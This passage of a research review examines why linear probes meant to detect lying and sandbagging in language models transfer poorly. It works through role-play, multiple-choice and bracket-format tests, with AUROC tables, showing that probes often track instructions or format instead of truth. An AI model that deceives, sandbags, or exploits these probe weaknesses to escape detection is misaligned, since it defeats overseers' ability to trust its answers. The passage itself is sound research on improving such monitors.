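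In one of the study's examples, the system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out information. A user asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The default probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, and that the probe trained on overt lies may depend more on whether the answer is correct.

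It is less certain that either probe detects an intention. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the training label is whether the instruction was deceptive. In the paper's game of allies and rivals, probes trained this way did not rank actual lies consistently. A model can read a deceptive instruction and ignore it, so some of these probes may mainly detect the instruction.

The training replies are also unnatural, since the researchers insert them instead of letting the model write them. Anthropic tested whether this explains poor transfer by collecting models' own lies in 12 settings and fine-tuning the same models to recognise them. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Although these detectors were fine-tuned models rather than linear probes, the result suggests that training on more natural lies would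 not fix poor transfer on its own.

### From free dialogue to multiple-choice answers

In a small study posted on a forum in September 2026, probes trained on role-play dialogues tended to rank deceptive replies as more honest than honest ones when applied to sandbagging replies. This reversal occurred in all five Llama and Gemma models tested (1 to 9 billion parameters), with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Each probe used the average hidden state over the whole reply.

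The role-play data was free dialogue, while the sandbagging data contained multiple-choice answers with some reasoning and a fixed set of tags. In a 100-token reply, a four-token answer contributes only 4% of the average. The rest reflects the reasoning, tags and general style, which all differed between the two datasets.

In a follow-up, the author replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer, and also tried averaging over only the last four tokens. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B. Each row uses a separate probe, trained on role-play with that row's averaging method.

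| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The inversion disappeared for the original replies when the probe used only the last four tokens. The fixed sentence helped with one averaging method and hurt with the other, and no combination gave a useful detector. Removing only the tags had made little difference in earlier tests, so the tags alone are unlikely to explain the inversion. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had shown a reply to be deceptive, so it changed more than the format.

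This study deserves little weight. It is one person's informal work, and the follow-up's main test used a single model. The five models were also given the same replies, written by a larger model, so they aren't five independent tests. The source of a sandbagging question alone predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have relied on it. The study gives researchers a reason to report which tokens they averaged, but it can't show how often that choice reverses a result. The 0.6% that Natarajan and colleagues attribute to token choice doesn't show this either, because an average over many probes can hide a large effect between two particular formats.

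### A changed representation or a learned format

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives the clearest evidence on why transfer fails. It applied several frozen probes to the same replies from Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, the system prompt requires a number in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]", so the true answer always has the wrong format. A probe trained on bare statements had an AUROC of 0.070, and one trained on instruction pairs had 0.170. Every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5, which means it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, and the exception did the same in several of the other tests.

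The researchers then trained a new probe on statements together with questions whose instructions required the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test. The model's hidden states therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other probes had learned to associate truth with following instructions.

Another test uses a prompt closer to a few-shot prompt, with 16 earlier questions, 14 of them answered wrongly, and a rule that rewards wrong answers. The bare-statement probe still scored 0.982, while the instruction-pair probe fell to 0.399. However, the prompt also gives the factual answer to every question, including the last one, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches it. The bare-statement result may therefore be less reassuring than it looks next to the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found after two wrong answers.

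In a third test, the model plays characters such as a flat-earther. When true replies came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.862. When both kinds of reply followed the character's system prompt, it scored 0.438, which suggests it had relied on the difference between the prompts. The new probe's score barely changed, from 0.980 to 0.976. Some of its success could come from tone, because the true replies still sounded like an assistant and the false ones like the character.

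The next table compares how far each experiment can separate a changed representation from a learned format.

| Experiment | Probes used on the new text | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Haller and colleagues | Newly trained, at a fixed layer | A learned format can't be the whole cause, but the truth signal may have weakened or moved to another layer |
| *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* | Frozen only | Neither explanation |
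| Natarajan and colleagues | Frozen, and newly trained on each dataset | The replies stayed separable, perhaps because of dataset features |
| The forum study | Frozen, and newly trained on each dataset | The same, with stronger signs of dataset features |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | Several frozen probes on the same replies | Truth stayed readable in the bracket test while other probes inverted |

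The evidence suggests that deception probes more likely fail because they learned a format or instruction than because the truth signal was lost. But the new probe's training set did not remove every possible cue. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe, which involves asking the model whether it lied, was nearly perfect on the bracket, wrong-answer and belief tests, but scored only 0.171 when true and false replies shared a character's prompt. It must have been tracking something that none of the three tests had isolated.

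The evidence that the representation changes comes mainly from Haller and colleagues, and it is weaker because they used a fixed layer. To find out whether the truth signal disappeared or only moved, one could train new probes at every layer on the altered statements that the model still judges correctly.
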